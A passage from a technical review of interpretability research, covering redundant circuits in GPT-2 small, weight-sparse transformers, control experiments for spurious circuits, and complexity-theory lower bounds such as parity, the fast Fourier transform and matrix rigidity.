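ACDC's IOI circuit also failed when run on its own, with an accuracy of 51.6%, whereas DiscoGP's scored 100% with a similar number of edges. Much of this difference may come from a mismatch in ablation methods. ACDC searched for its circuit by patching in signals from other prompts, but Yu and colleagues tested it by replacing signals with zeros. In a later replication that used the same kind of ablation for search and test, ACDC's circuits averaged 90.75% with patching and 87.5% with zeros, though the circuits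 found with zeros were about six times as large.

### Two circuits for each task

The later study is by Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), who searched for redundancy directly in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They first ran DiscoGP to find one circuit, then ran it again with an extra penalty for reusing that circuit's edges:

overlap penalty = (1/|E|) × Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e of the first circuit

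Here |E| is the number of edges in the network, and l_e is the adjustable number that controls each edge's mask. The function σ turns l_e into a value between 0 and 1 that is high when the search is likely to keep the edge. The second run therefore has to do the task with different edges wherever it can.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the two runs gave these circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
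| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges (1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491), or 1.9% of the edges in at least one set, so the actual overlap is very small but about twice the chance level.

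The results were similar on eight other sets of prompts, which covered agreement and completing Python documentation. The circuits' accuracy ranged from 91% to 100%, and their overlap from 5% to 11%. Without the penalty, circuits from two runs that differed only in their random starting values overlapped by 18–26%. So the penalty removed much of the overlap, but most of the edges differed between runs even without it.

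The circuits look much less distinct and much less sparse when counted in nodes. Circuit A includes 68% of the nodes and circuit B includes 73%. Of the nodes that appear in at least one of the circuits, 64% appear in both, so the two circuits mostly connect the same nodes in different ways.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no single mechanism, and that the network's behaviour comes from "competing, partially redundant mechanisms". They call this the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. "Dense" here refers to how much of the network could take part in the task, rather than to a large K. Over 20 runs with the penalty, the circuits together covered 7,382 edges, or 23% of the network. A circuit with 3.6% of the edges still refutes the claim that IOI needs most of them under these settings, and finding a second small circuit doesn't change that.

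They also argue theoretically that two very different circuits must have nearly the same effect. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, a circuit's effect is the sum of these amounts, and there are so many possible circuits that two very different ones must have nearly the same sum. But the proof treats the outputs of heads and MLPs as the edges, so GPT-2 small has only 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Each logit that the two circuits have to match at least doubles the number of circuits the proof requires. The proof therefore guarantees nothing once 156 logits have to match, such as those of two names on 78 prompts. Finer edges would raise this limit. The proof also assumes that the two circuits match the full model, and shows only that they match each other.

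### The edges that every run kept

The 20 runs also produced evidence of a common core. Eleven edges appeared in every IOI circuit, even though the search penalised reusing them. By chance, even three circuits of this size would share less than one edge on average. Chen and colleagues stress how small the intersection is, but also report that these 11 edges alone are enough to get over 90% of the prompts right.

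Chen and colleagues then searched within the 11 edges and found three that score 86.7% by themselves. These form a single chain from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of one attention head in layer 10, and then to the output. When they prevented DiscoGP from using the three edges, it couldn't find an IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

It did find working circuits without these edges after they split IOI by the order of the names, which they take as evidence that the edges aren't essential. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name mentioned in one half and the second in the other, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name is repeated. The result therefore doesn't show that the edges are dispensable for the mixed task, where position alone doesn't identify the answer.

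### Whether the network uses these circuits

Bhaskar and colleagues found much more agreement between runs. For each of three tasks, they ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds and compared all 66 pairs of circuits. The overlap (intersection over union) was generally between 50% and 70%, so two circuits of equal size shared about 67–82% of their edges. They suggest that some parts of the circuits may be vital and others redundant.

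The measure of faithfulness explains part of the difference from DiscoGP, because a looser measure allows smaller circuits and more of them. Edge Pruning optimizes a circuit to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, while DiscoGP optimizes it only to give the right answer. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with its usual measure, the lowest overlap between any two runs was 34%. With a measure that covered only the task, the lowest overlap fell to 6.4%, and the circuits shrank from an average of 499 edges to 320.

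These results may mean that the computation really is spread out, and that each search finds one of many routes the network uses. Several observations fit this interpretation. Changing only the order in which ACDC visits the heads in a layer gives noticeably different circuits. In the Pythia models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, repeated extractions also gave different circuits, but these worked equally well on each other's prompts. And GPT-2 small is known to have backup heads for IOI. Chen and colleagues go further and say that their circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backups, which take over only after damage.

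The search may instead create some of these circuits. A learned mask can choose among thousands of edges, so it may find a combination that gives the right name even if those edges never work together in the full network. The three-edge chain may be an example. Cutting any one of its edges breaks the chain, but accuracy in the full model stayed at 99.8% or higher after any single cut. Cutting any two edges lowered it to about 31%. Since one cut already breaks the chain, this drop must come from other paths that use the same edges.

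The wiring also suggests how the chain could get the right answer by accident. The chain's head in layer 10 is one of those that Wang and colleagues found attending to the right name and lowering its score in the full network. In the chain, this head gets no input that directs its attention, so it should weight all positions about equally. If it lowers the score of every name it attends to, it lowers the repeated name's score twice and the right name's only once, so the right name scores higher. The chain would then be a real part of GPT-2 small that solves the task in a way the full network doesn't.

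The accuracy of about 46% after removing circuit A or B doesn't show which reading is right, because removing A also removes the 96 edges it shares with B. That leaves 93% of B in place, but B may need the missing edges, as in the 24-unit example. A better test is to remove only the 1,062 edges unique to A, leaving B whole within the rest of the network, and then do the reverse. If the network still does the task both times, A and B can at least replace each other there. If it fails when A's unique edges are removed, B works only when the rest of the network is switched off, and its perfect score in isolation is weak evidence of how the network normally operates.

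Passing this test wouldn't show that both circuits are active at once, since one could be a backup. To check, an experimenter can leave the rest of the network intact and replace the signals on the edges that belong only to A with signals from a prompt that has a different answer, then do the same for B. If each change moves the network's preference towards the other answer, the network uses both sets of edges. Bhaskar and colleagues made a simpler comparison for Edge Pruning, removing each edge of a circuit once from the circuit and once from the full model. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but some edges mattered slightly to the circuit and not at all to the model.

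## Control experiments for false sparsity and false density

A search can assemble a small circuit that the network doesn't use, which is false sparsity. It can also miss a small circuit that exists, which is false density. Researchers can estimate these risks by running the same analysis on cases where they already know what a sound method should find. The table lists the controls in the order to run them, starting with those that need the least computation.

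| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random circuits of the same size | Almost any circuit of this size would do the task |
| Frozen normalisation scales | The circuit works only because normalisation amplifies a weak signal |
| Inputs outside the pruning set | The circuit relies on a shortcut that works only on the prompts used in the search |
| A nonsense task | The search can produce whatever behaviour the researcher asks for |
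| Random weights | The small circuit or sparse features owe nothing to training |
| A planted circuit, before and after a change of basis | The analysis misses small circuits, or finds them only in convenient coordinates |

The planted-circuit control tests for false density, and the other controls test for false sparsity. Several of them are relevant to the small circuits that Gao and colleagues found in weight-sparse transformers.

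### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues begin training with dense weight matrices. After each training step, they keep only the largest entries in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, they lower the number of entries they keep until it reaches the target. A concept spread over many channels (coordinates) of the residual stream would need many nonzero weights, so this training discourages such spreading.

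They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. To find a circuit, they learn a mask like that of Bhaskar and colleagues, but it switches units instead of edges and replaces a removed unit's output with its mean over the training data. Each switch is fully on or off even during the search. This on/off step has no useful gradient, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The search reduces the task loss and the number of units together, and it uses the same switches for all prompts and token positions.

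Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. For each model and task, they ran the search 256 times with different settings. It found much smaller circuits than ranking units by attribution did.

They preferred mean ablation to patching because the circuits found with patching left out parts of the mechanism. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching never changes the name, and the circuit can omit the units that copy the name.

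### Whether dense models compute densely

Circuits in dense models were about 16 times as large as those in sparse models of equal loss. Ablating a sparse model's circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The comparison counts neurons, attention channels and residual-stream channels, so it doesn't show that ordinary models compute densely in every basis. Ordinary training does little to align each concept with its own residual-stream channel. An ordinary model's circuits could be large in this count because its concepts lie along other directions.

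Gao and colleagues also measure size mainly by the number of edges, which enlarges the gap. A dense matrix with four times as many input and output units has 16 times as many edges.

Having many zero weights doesn't seem to be enough to make a network's circuits small. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that the circuits of a dense vision transformer contained 7.3% of its attention heads and MLP units, and that the figure was 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points higher in models pruned after training. This suggests that the small circuits of Gao and colleagues depend on training the model under a sparsity constraint, which probably changes how it computes. Their sparse model shows that a network can reach a given loss with small circuits, but not that the dense network contains those circuits.

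*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* extends the comparison to single weights. An automated system wrote a short description of when each weight matters, then checked it on new data from the full training distribution. It could explain 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5–9% in two dense ones. This comparison has the same limitation because it evaluates the dense models using the weights between their original units.

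Gao and colleagues addressed the question more directly by training a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one. A bridge before each attention block and MLP translates between the two models' activations. Its encoder maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and its linear decoder maps in the other direction. The training rewards accurate translation. It also runs the first part of one model, passes the activations through a bridge into the rest of the other, and rewards outputs that match the dense model's.

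They then changed one channel in the sparse model and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. When they switched a channel for quote type from double to single, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second channel distinguishes lines that should end in a colon, such as "while True", from lines such as "return True". Changing it also had the expected effect, but a weaker one.

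The bridges support the explanation that the dense model's units are poorly aligned with its concepts, because a single direction in the dense model behaves like one channel in the sparse model. But like the earlier steering results, these experiments don't show that a few such directions would be enough to perform the task. A stronger test would be to translate a whole sparse circuit into the dense model and ablate everything else there.

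Gao and colleagues call the bridge results preliminary, and both examples use four-layer models. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, which makes the comparison hard to repeat on large models.

### Random circuits of the same size

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. On average, a circuit alone gave the right word 1.01 times its original probability. Ablating the circuit reduced the probability to a median of 12% of its original value. On one of the prompts, ablating 11 random neurons left the probability at 99.8% of its original value.

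Comparing against random choice can also expose a poor search method. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares ways of choosing which units to keep when shrinking a model. The best circuit-based ranking retained 98.6% of the original accuracy, but another retained only 50.2%, no better than choosing units at random.

The random circuits should have the same number of units in each layer and of each type as the real one. Otherwise, the real circuit could outperform them merely because it has more units in a layer that matters for every task. *Sparse but Not Simpler* uses random circuits matched in this way to test whether circuits for different image classes share a core set of nodes. In the dense model, 2.66% of the nodes appeared in the circuits of at least 90% of the classes, compared with 0.19% for the random circuits.

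Outperforming random circuits is only weak evidence that the network uses a circuit. Learning a mask searches an enormous number of possible circuits, so it could find one that outperforms a few random draws by chance.

### Frozen normalisation scales

A researcher who replicated the work of Gao and colleagues found several signs of such accidents. They used small models trained on simple stories and tested three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of indirect object identification (IOI), and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

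One problem came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its typical size before a layer reads it. Suppose that in the full model the stream has a size of 10 and the signal for the right answer is 5, so the normalised signal is 0.5. If ablation reduces the stream's size to 1, a circuit that supplies a signal of only 0.5 produces the same normalised signal. The circuit then appears to account for the whole signal, although it supplies only a tenth of it.

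To prevent this, the researcher recorded the divisors in the full model on each batch of prompts and used them when running the circuit. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be 0.05 instead of 0.5. With the divisors frozen, the search needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss.

Freezing the divisors made the larger IOI model's circuits more faithful on a new kind of prompt, but made the smaller model's circuits less faithful. The researcher had tuned the search settings once for each model and task, so an unlucky choice might explain the difference.

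The output can also be rescaled. Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to each circuit's final logits, and say it's unclear whether this is justified in general. The fit could restore a weak signal even when the divisors are frozen, so the control should also leave the logits as they are.

### Inputs outside the pruning set

The new prompts in the IOI experiment distinguished two rules that had given the same answers during the search. In a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should continue with "him", because the pronoun refers to Leo. The search used only prompts with one male and one female name, so a circuit could answer correctly either by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or by choosing the opposite of the one that matches the second.

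If both names are male, the first rule still gives "him", but the second gives "her". The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender prompts and 0.89 on the original prompts, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule.

The researcher ran the search 100 times, changing only the starting values of the masks and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15 on the original kind of prompt. On same-gender prompts, some of these circuits worked, but many gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero. The circuits that failed followed the second rule, although the network itself mostly followed the first.

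This control works best with prompts on which two plausible mechanisms give different answers. New sentences with the same structure as the old ones would not have exposed the problem.

Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that passed. It closes nested lists by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and comparing the average with a threshold. If two brackets each give a signal of 1, the average is 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. They therefore predicted that the full model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite mistake.

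Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This hints that they use a similar method, but it doesn't show how many units they use for it.

### Nonsense tasks

The researcher who replicated the work created a nonsense task by keeping the pronoun prompts but changing the answers. The circuit had to produce "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. There was no reason to expect the model to have learned this rule, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a typical probability above 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

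The circuit was probably small because the network already computes whether a name is male or female. The search only had to find nodes that happened to connect this information to the new words.

The size of a nonsense circuit can therefore serve as a baseline. A 10-node circuit for the real task is smaller than the one the search assembled for an arbitrary rule. If the real task had needed 30 nodes, its circuit would have been no smaller than the nonsense one, and its size would have been little evidence of a learned mechanism. Several nonsense rules would give a better baseline than one, since some may be easier than others.

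The researcher also compared how nodes behaved in the circuit and in the full model. In the full model, one node was active on male names, with positive values, but in an IOI circuit it was active on female names, with negative values. Another node detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model.

Pruning could also change attention. In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name when the model predicted a pronoun. After pruning, the head attended equally to every token but kept only the value channels that responded strongly to names, so it still passed on the right information.

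These findings challenge an argument for mean ablation. Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation can push activations outside their normal range, but expect this to harm performance much more often than it helps. That may be true of a typical set of removals, but the search selects for the unusual sets where it helps.

The replication used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, so it does not directly test their circuits. With mean ablation, the pronoun circuits would have had about 100 nodes. The researcher thought these circuits might also have been more faithful, so the failures could be less common with mean ablation.

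In a reply, a researcher who works on dividing weights into parts reported similar problems. In a very large network, a search can find ablations whose effects cancel to produce almost any output, as with the earlier units that contributed +3 and −3. The researcher recommended partial ablations, chosen at random or by a restricted adversary, and argued that these would make freezing normalisation unnecessary. He or she also suspected that recent neuron circuits have the same problem, but hadn't checked.

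### Random weights

Earlier studies showed that learned masks can do well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights. Another reply to the replication compared learning such a mask to searching through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one works as a screw. Finding one wouldn't prove that you can't learn anything about a real screw's purpose from its shape.

The same reply asked whether the result was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a random network contains small subnetworks that can learn a task well. The writer conceded after someone pointed out that those subnetworks still need training, whereas the masks worked with the random weights unchanged.

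For the control, a researcher replaces each weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance, then repeats the circuit search. The comparison should use task loss rather than faithfulness, because a random network has no useful behaviour to reproduce. If the random network needs 300 units to reach a loss that the trained network reaches with 20, training accounts for most of the difference. If both need about 20, the size of the circuit is weak evidence of what the trained network learned.

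Learned features need a similar control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. Another language model described what activated each feature, then used the description to predict where the feature would be active. For the largest model, these predictions were about as accurate for the randomised versions as for the trained one. Accuracy was close to chance when random noise replaced the word vectors, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

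Heap and colleagues' SAEs always keep 32 features active per token, so the number of active features couldn't have distinguished trained networks from random ones. They suggest that text may already have a sparse structure, which random layers preserve or even amplify.

One measure, the range of tokens a feature responds to, did separate trained networks from random ones. The range was wider in later layers of the trained models, which is consistent with more abstract concepts. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

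Other measures can also distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. *SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs for the trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1b. The trained model's SAEs scored much better on most tests that used labelled concepts, including a test of whether a few features could identify a concept. The untrained model's SAEs scored higher on one test of removing concepts, but this comparison may be misleading because classifiers started from a much lower accuracy on the untrained model.

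### Connections in trained and random networks

A density claim also concerns connections, which these feature scores don't measure. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on an MLP's inputs and another on its outputs. They measured the connection from input feature j to output feature i by the slope

J_ij = ∂(output feature i) / ∂(input feature j)

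The training loss adds a penalty on these slopes, the entries of the Jacobian, to the two reconstruction errors:

loss = input error + output error + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

Each SAE keeps k = 32 features active per token, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 slopes can be nonzero. Few of these are exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues measured the share whose absolute value exceeds a small threshold, such as 0.01, and averaged it over 10 million tokens.

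A slope describes only the effect of a small change, but most of these connections were close to linear. For 97.7% of the pairs in layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the slope almost exactly predicted the effect of lowering the input feature by 1. That is a large change, since the median value of an active input feature was 2.5.

Trained transformers had a substantially smaller share of large slopes than randomly initialised ones, both with ordinary SAEs and with the Jacobian penalty. The penalty also had a much larger effect in the trained networks. The method therefore seems to find structure that comes from training, not only sparsity that its own penalty creates. Farnik and colleagues plot the gap between trained and randomly initialised networks for Pythia-410m and Pythia-70m but don't give percentages.

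The share of connections above a fixed threshold depends on the overall size of their slopes as well as on their relative sizes. Suppose a network has two connections with slopes of 0.05 and eight with slopes of 0.006, so that 20% exceed a threshold of 0.01. Doubling every slope would put all ten above the threshold, although their relative sizes would be the same. Farnik and colleagues checked for this when comparing Jacobian SAEs with ordinary ones, and found that the slopes were slightly smaller in the Jacobian SAEs but that the main change was greater sparsity. The comparison of trained and random networks needs the same check.

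The result shows why random networks are a useful baseline for connections even when they score well on feature descriptions. Because the method covers only one MLP at a time, it can't establish that a whole behaviour has a small circuit.

### Planted circuits

To test for false density, a researcher needs a network known to have a small circuit. This could be a Tracr model or one of the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues released with their circuits, once those circuits have passed the controls above.

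The researcher first analyses the network in its own coordinates, then changes the basis without changing what the network computes. For the residual stream, the rotation described earlier does this. A rotation R doesn't change a vector's length, so it doesn't affect a normalisation step that only divides by the stream's typical size. A layer that reads with the matrix W therefore receives the same input as before:

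(W Rᵀ) · norm(R x) = W · norm(x)

Suppose a circuit reads one of 64 channels, and the rotation spreads that channel evenly over all 64 new coordinates. Each new coordinate carries 1/64 of the signal, so the circuit needs 58 of them to keep 90% of the signal. The circuit now uses 91% of the coordinates instead of 1.6%, although the network's outputs are unchanged.

The researcher then runs the full analysis on the rotated network, including any methods for finding a better basis. The results indicate how to interpret a large circuit that the same analysis finds in an ordinary network:

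| Planted circuit in its own coordinates | After rotation | Interpretation of a large circuit elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Found small | Found small | Stronger evidence of density, because a rotation alone didn't mislead the analysis |
| Found small | Appears large | Weak evidence, because the coordinates may be responsible |
| Appears large | Either | Weak evidence, because the search, ablation or tolerance may be responsible |

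The rotation could also help explain the sixteenfold gap between weight-sparse and dense models. If a sparse model's circuits grew about 16 times larger after rotation, poor alignment alone could produce a gap of that size. Nobody appears to have published this test.

The models of Gao and colleagues keep only the largest values that each layer reads from or writes to the stream. This selection treats each channel separately, so, as with ReLU, the rotated network also has to undo the rotation before each selection to compute the same function.

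A rotation is also an easier test than superposition. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct total number of features and the correct number active at a time.

When all the features were equally common, one kind of SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the best SAE recovered 43% and the others recovered 7–9%. The SAEs found mainly the most common features.

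Scores on real activations may not reveal such failures. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. A dictionary could therefore score well but lack the features in which a circuit is small, and an analyst could mistake the resulting large circuit for dense computation.

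## What could prove that no sparse decomposition exists

A search can fail to find a small circuit even when one exists. To show that a computation is dense in general, a researcher must prove that no circuit below some size, in any admissible decomposition, reproduces the computation within the error tolerance. Nobody appears to have published such a proof, called a lower bound, for a trained language model.

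Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem needs, have tried to prove similar statements about idealised functions since the 1940s. Their results don't apply directly to trained networks, but they show what a proof of density requires and how unreliable expectations are without one. In this field, a circuit is a network of logic gates rather than a subset of a larger network. Each gate reads two bits and outputs one, and a circuit's size is its number of gates.

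### Parity

The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Parity is completely dense when measured by the number of inputs it depends on, because flipping any bit flips the answer. If an analyst replaces even one input with a random bit, the output is right only half the time.

Computing the parity of n bits takes only a chain of n − 1 XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. For 1,000 bits, that is 999 gates with 1,998 incoming wires, whereas a fully connected layer from 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons has a million connections.

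In this case the lower bound is easy to prove. Each gate joins at most two separate signals into one, so joining n inputs into a single output takes at least n − 1 gates. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) gives the full proof for any function that depends on all its inputs. The chain of XOR gates uses exactly n − 1 gates, so it is as small as possible. Proving a higher bound for another function would require more than showing that it depends on every input.

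Parity is even simpler in a Fourier expansion, which writes a function of n bits as a weighted sum of 2ⁿ products, one for each subset of the inputs. If each bit is written as +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, parity is the product of all the bits, so its expansion has one term. The AND of n bits also needs only n − 1 gates, but its expansion is

(1 − x₁)/2 × (1 − x₂)/2 × ... × (1 − xₙ)/2

The Fourier expansion of AND on n bits has 2ⁿ nonzero terms. For ten bits, AND therefore looks as dense as possible in the Fourier basis, with 1,024 terms, while parity looks as sparse as possible, with one.

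The minimum number of gates also depends on which gates the circuit may use. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) reworks an older proof that parity needs at least 3(n − 1) gates if no gate can compute XOR or its negation. Limiting depth can raise the minimum far more. Suppose the circuit must be a single OR of several ANDs, where each gate can have any number of inputs. Flipping any bit changes the parity but wouldn't change the output of an AND that ignored that bit, so each AND has to test all n bits and can detect only one input string. Half of the 2ⁿ strings have odd parity, so 20 bits need 524,288 ANDs, compared with 19 XOR gates when depth is unlimited.

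### A dense matrix made of sparse stages

The discrete Fourier transform converts a list of N numbers into N frequencies. The entry in row k and column j of its matrix is ωʲᵏ, where ω = e^(2πi/N). Every entry has an absolute value of 1, so none is zero and ranking them by size wouldn't help. For N = 1,024, the matrix has 1,048,576 nonzero entries.

The fast Fourier transform computes exactly the same outputs with far fewer connections. It first transforms the even-numbered and odd-numbered inputs separately, which gives two lists of 512 numbers, E and O. It then combines them:

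Xₖ = Eₖ + ωᵏOₖ

Xₖ₊₅₁₂ = Eₖ − ωᵏOₖ

Each output depends on two numbers, so this stage has 1,024 × 2 = 2,048 nonzero entries. The two smaller transforms split in the same way, and after ten rounds only single numbers are left. The ten stages together have 20,480 nonzero entries, about a fiftieth of the original number. Putting the inputs in the right order adds another 1,024 nonzero entries.

In this example, connecting the inputs directly to the outputs takes all 1,048,576 connections, however well the analyst searches, but adding nine layers of new units to hold intermediate values reduces the number to about 2% of that. Showing that a computation is dense in general requires ruling out every such factorisation, including ones nobody has thought of.

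The ten stages may not use the fewest operations either. According to *Superlogarithmic-Rank Matrix Rigidity for the Walsh-Hadamard Transform* (Alman, 2026), the smallest known arithmetic circuits for this transform on power-of-two sizes came from a different approach in 2023.

The transform has a sparse factorisation, but a network that computes the transform may not do so in those stages. If the network stores the transform as one matrix, its activations never contain the intermediate values, so an experimenter can't ablate them.

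### Matrices that experts expected to be rigid

Leslie Valiant introduced matrix rigidity in 1977 as a way of proving that some matrices have no economical implementation. The rigidity of a matrix A at rank r is

R_A(r) = the smallest number of entries one must change to reduce the rank of A to r

A matrix with low rigidity is the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one. For example, a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else has full rank and no zeros, but changing its 1,024 diagonal entries to 1 reduces its rank to 1. Multiplying by the original matrix therefore takes only one shared unit, which reads every input and writes to every output, plus 1,024 direct connections. This uses 3,072 connections instead of more than a million.

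Valiant showed that if a small, shallow circuit computes a linear function, the function's matrix is the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one. *Probabilistic Rank and Matrix Rigidity* (Alman and Williams, 2016) restates his result for N inputs. If the circuit has O(N) addition gates and O(log N) depth, then for any fixed ε > 0, changing N^(1+ε) entries of the matrix can reduce its rank to about N/log log N. In the proof, Valiant removes a few wires so that each output depends on only a few inputs through the remaining ones. The removed wires account for the low-rank part of the matrix, and the remaining wires account for the sparse part. If a matrix is too rigid, meaning that this many changes can't reduce its rank this far, no such circuit can compute it.

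Almost all matrices are rigid, meaning that substantially reducing their rank requires changing many entries. *Fourier and Circulant Matrices are Not Rigid* (Dvir and Liu, 2019) cites Valiant's result that for almost every N × N real matrix, reducing the rank to r requires changing at least (N − r)² entries. Halving the rank of a typical 1,024 × 1,024 matrix would therefore require changing at least 262,144 entries, a quarter of the total.

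Proving this for a particular matrix is the hard part. For decades, a favourite candidate was the Walsh–Hadamard matrix, whose columns are the parities of all subsets of the input bits. Its rows are orthogonal, which seemed a good reason to expect rigidity. Alman and Williams proved that it isn't rigid enough for Valiant's argument. As *Recent Progress on Matrix Rigidity* (2020) explains, they used a polynomial with few terms to build a low-rank approximation of the matrix, then corrected most of the wrong entries without raising the rank much. Dvir and Liu proved a similar result for Fourier matrices and for matrices in which each row is a shifted copy of the one above.

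These results don't show that the matrices have circuits with a constant number of gates per input. Alman and Williams doubt that the Walsh–Hadamard matrix has such a circuit, and conclude that rigidity is too coarse a measure to settle the question. The results do show that experts can reach the wrong conclusion even when they have a plausible reason to expect density and no one has found a counterexample for decades.

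Nobody has yet found an explicit matrix (one that a program can write out efficiently) that is rigid enough for Valiant's argument. *Spiky Rank and Its Applications to Rigidity and Circuits* (2026) describes the best constructions as falling well short. Alman recently proved that, in arithmetic modulo 3, changing 1% of the entries of the N × N Walsh–Hadamard matrix can't reduce its rank to (log₂ N)²/80 or below. The theorem starts at N = 2²⁰⁰⁰, where this rank is 50,000, while Valiant's argument would need a rank not far below N itself.

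Rigidity also requires an exact match in every entry that isn't changed, whereas a circuit in a trained network only has to match within a tolerance. So a weight matrix could be rigid in Valiant's sense and still have a good sparse approximation.

### Most functions are hard, but which ones?

In 1949, Claude Shannon proved that nearly all Boolean functions need enormous logic circuits. His proof works by showing that there are far more functions than small circuits, so it doesn't identify any specific function that needs an enormous one.

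Almost no function from 20 bits to one bit can be computed by a circuit of 30,000 two-input gates, because there are far fewer such circuits than functions. A function gives 0 or 1 on each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so describing an arbitrary function takes 1,048,576 bits. Describing a circuit takes 34 bits per gate, with 4 bits to specify which of the 16 possible operations the gate performs and 15 bits to name each of the two signals it reads. The whole circuit therefore takes 1,020,000 bits, and fewer than 1 in 2²⁸⁰⁰⁰ of the functions have a circuit of this size.

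For an explicit function, the best lower bounds are far smaller. Yianni and Allahyar give the record as about 4n gates, or about 80 gates for 20 bits. According to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026), no function in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check) is known to need even 10n gates.

The main technique is gate elimination, which involves fixing one input at a time and showing that each step removes several gates. Yianni and Allahyar used it to raise the proved minimum for a version of 3-SAT from n − 1 gates to about 2.4n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true, and most computer scientists believe that it needs circuits larger than any polynomial in n.

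Some evidence suggests that such proofs are inherently hard. *The Weak Rank Principle* (2026) shows that in one algebraic proof system, no statement of the form "this function has no circuit of size s" has a short proof once s is a large enough polynomial in n, even when the statement is true. Other proof systems may not have this limitation.

Lower bounds are easier to prove for circuits with few layers. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), a recent OpenAI paper gives an explicit function whose three-layer circuits need more than 2^(c√n) gates, for any constant c, once n is large enough. Nag's 2026 preprint, *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ∘ THR and THR ∘ THR*, reports a function that needs more than a constant times n³/log¹⁰ n wires in two-layer circuits of threshold gates, which resemble small neural networks.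 The logarithm makes this bound weak at realistic sizes. With base-two logarithms and a constant of 1, it gives about 100,000 wires for a million inputs, fewer than one wire per input.

The closest formal counterpart to "dense in every decomposition" may be a circuit model in which a gate can compute any function of any number of inputs. *Lower Bounds for Linear Operators* (2025) explains that counting gates is meaningless in this model, because one gate per output is always enough. Interpretability researchers have the same problem when they count the whole network as one unit. Complexity theorists count wires instead, and any lower bound they prove in this model also holds for every weaker kind of circuit. With n inputs and m outputs, nm wires are always enough. If every input and output matters, the circuit needs at least max(n, m) wires, and theorists try to prove that it needs many more.

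Shannon's argument doesn't show that a trained network's function is hard, because the network itself is a circuit for that function. At most, the function could need a circuit nearly as large as the network.

### A network that uses every neuron for every output

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on a task that has an obvious sparse solution. The universal-AND task gives the network m input bits, of which only s are 1, and asks for the AND of every pair. The network has one hidden layer of d neurons:

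y = ReLU(Wv + b)

z = Ry + c

Here v is the list of inputs, y the neuron activations and z the outputs. In the main setting, m = 100, s = 3 and d = 1,000, so 1,000 neurons have to support 4,950 ANDs.

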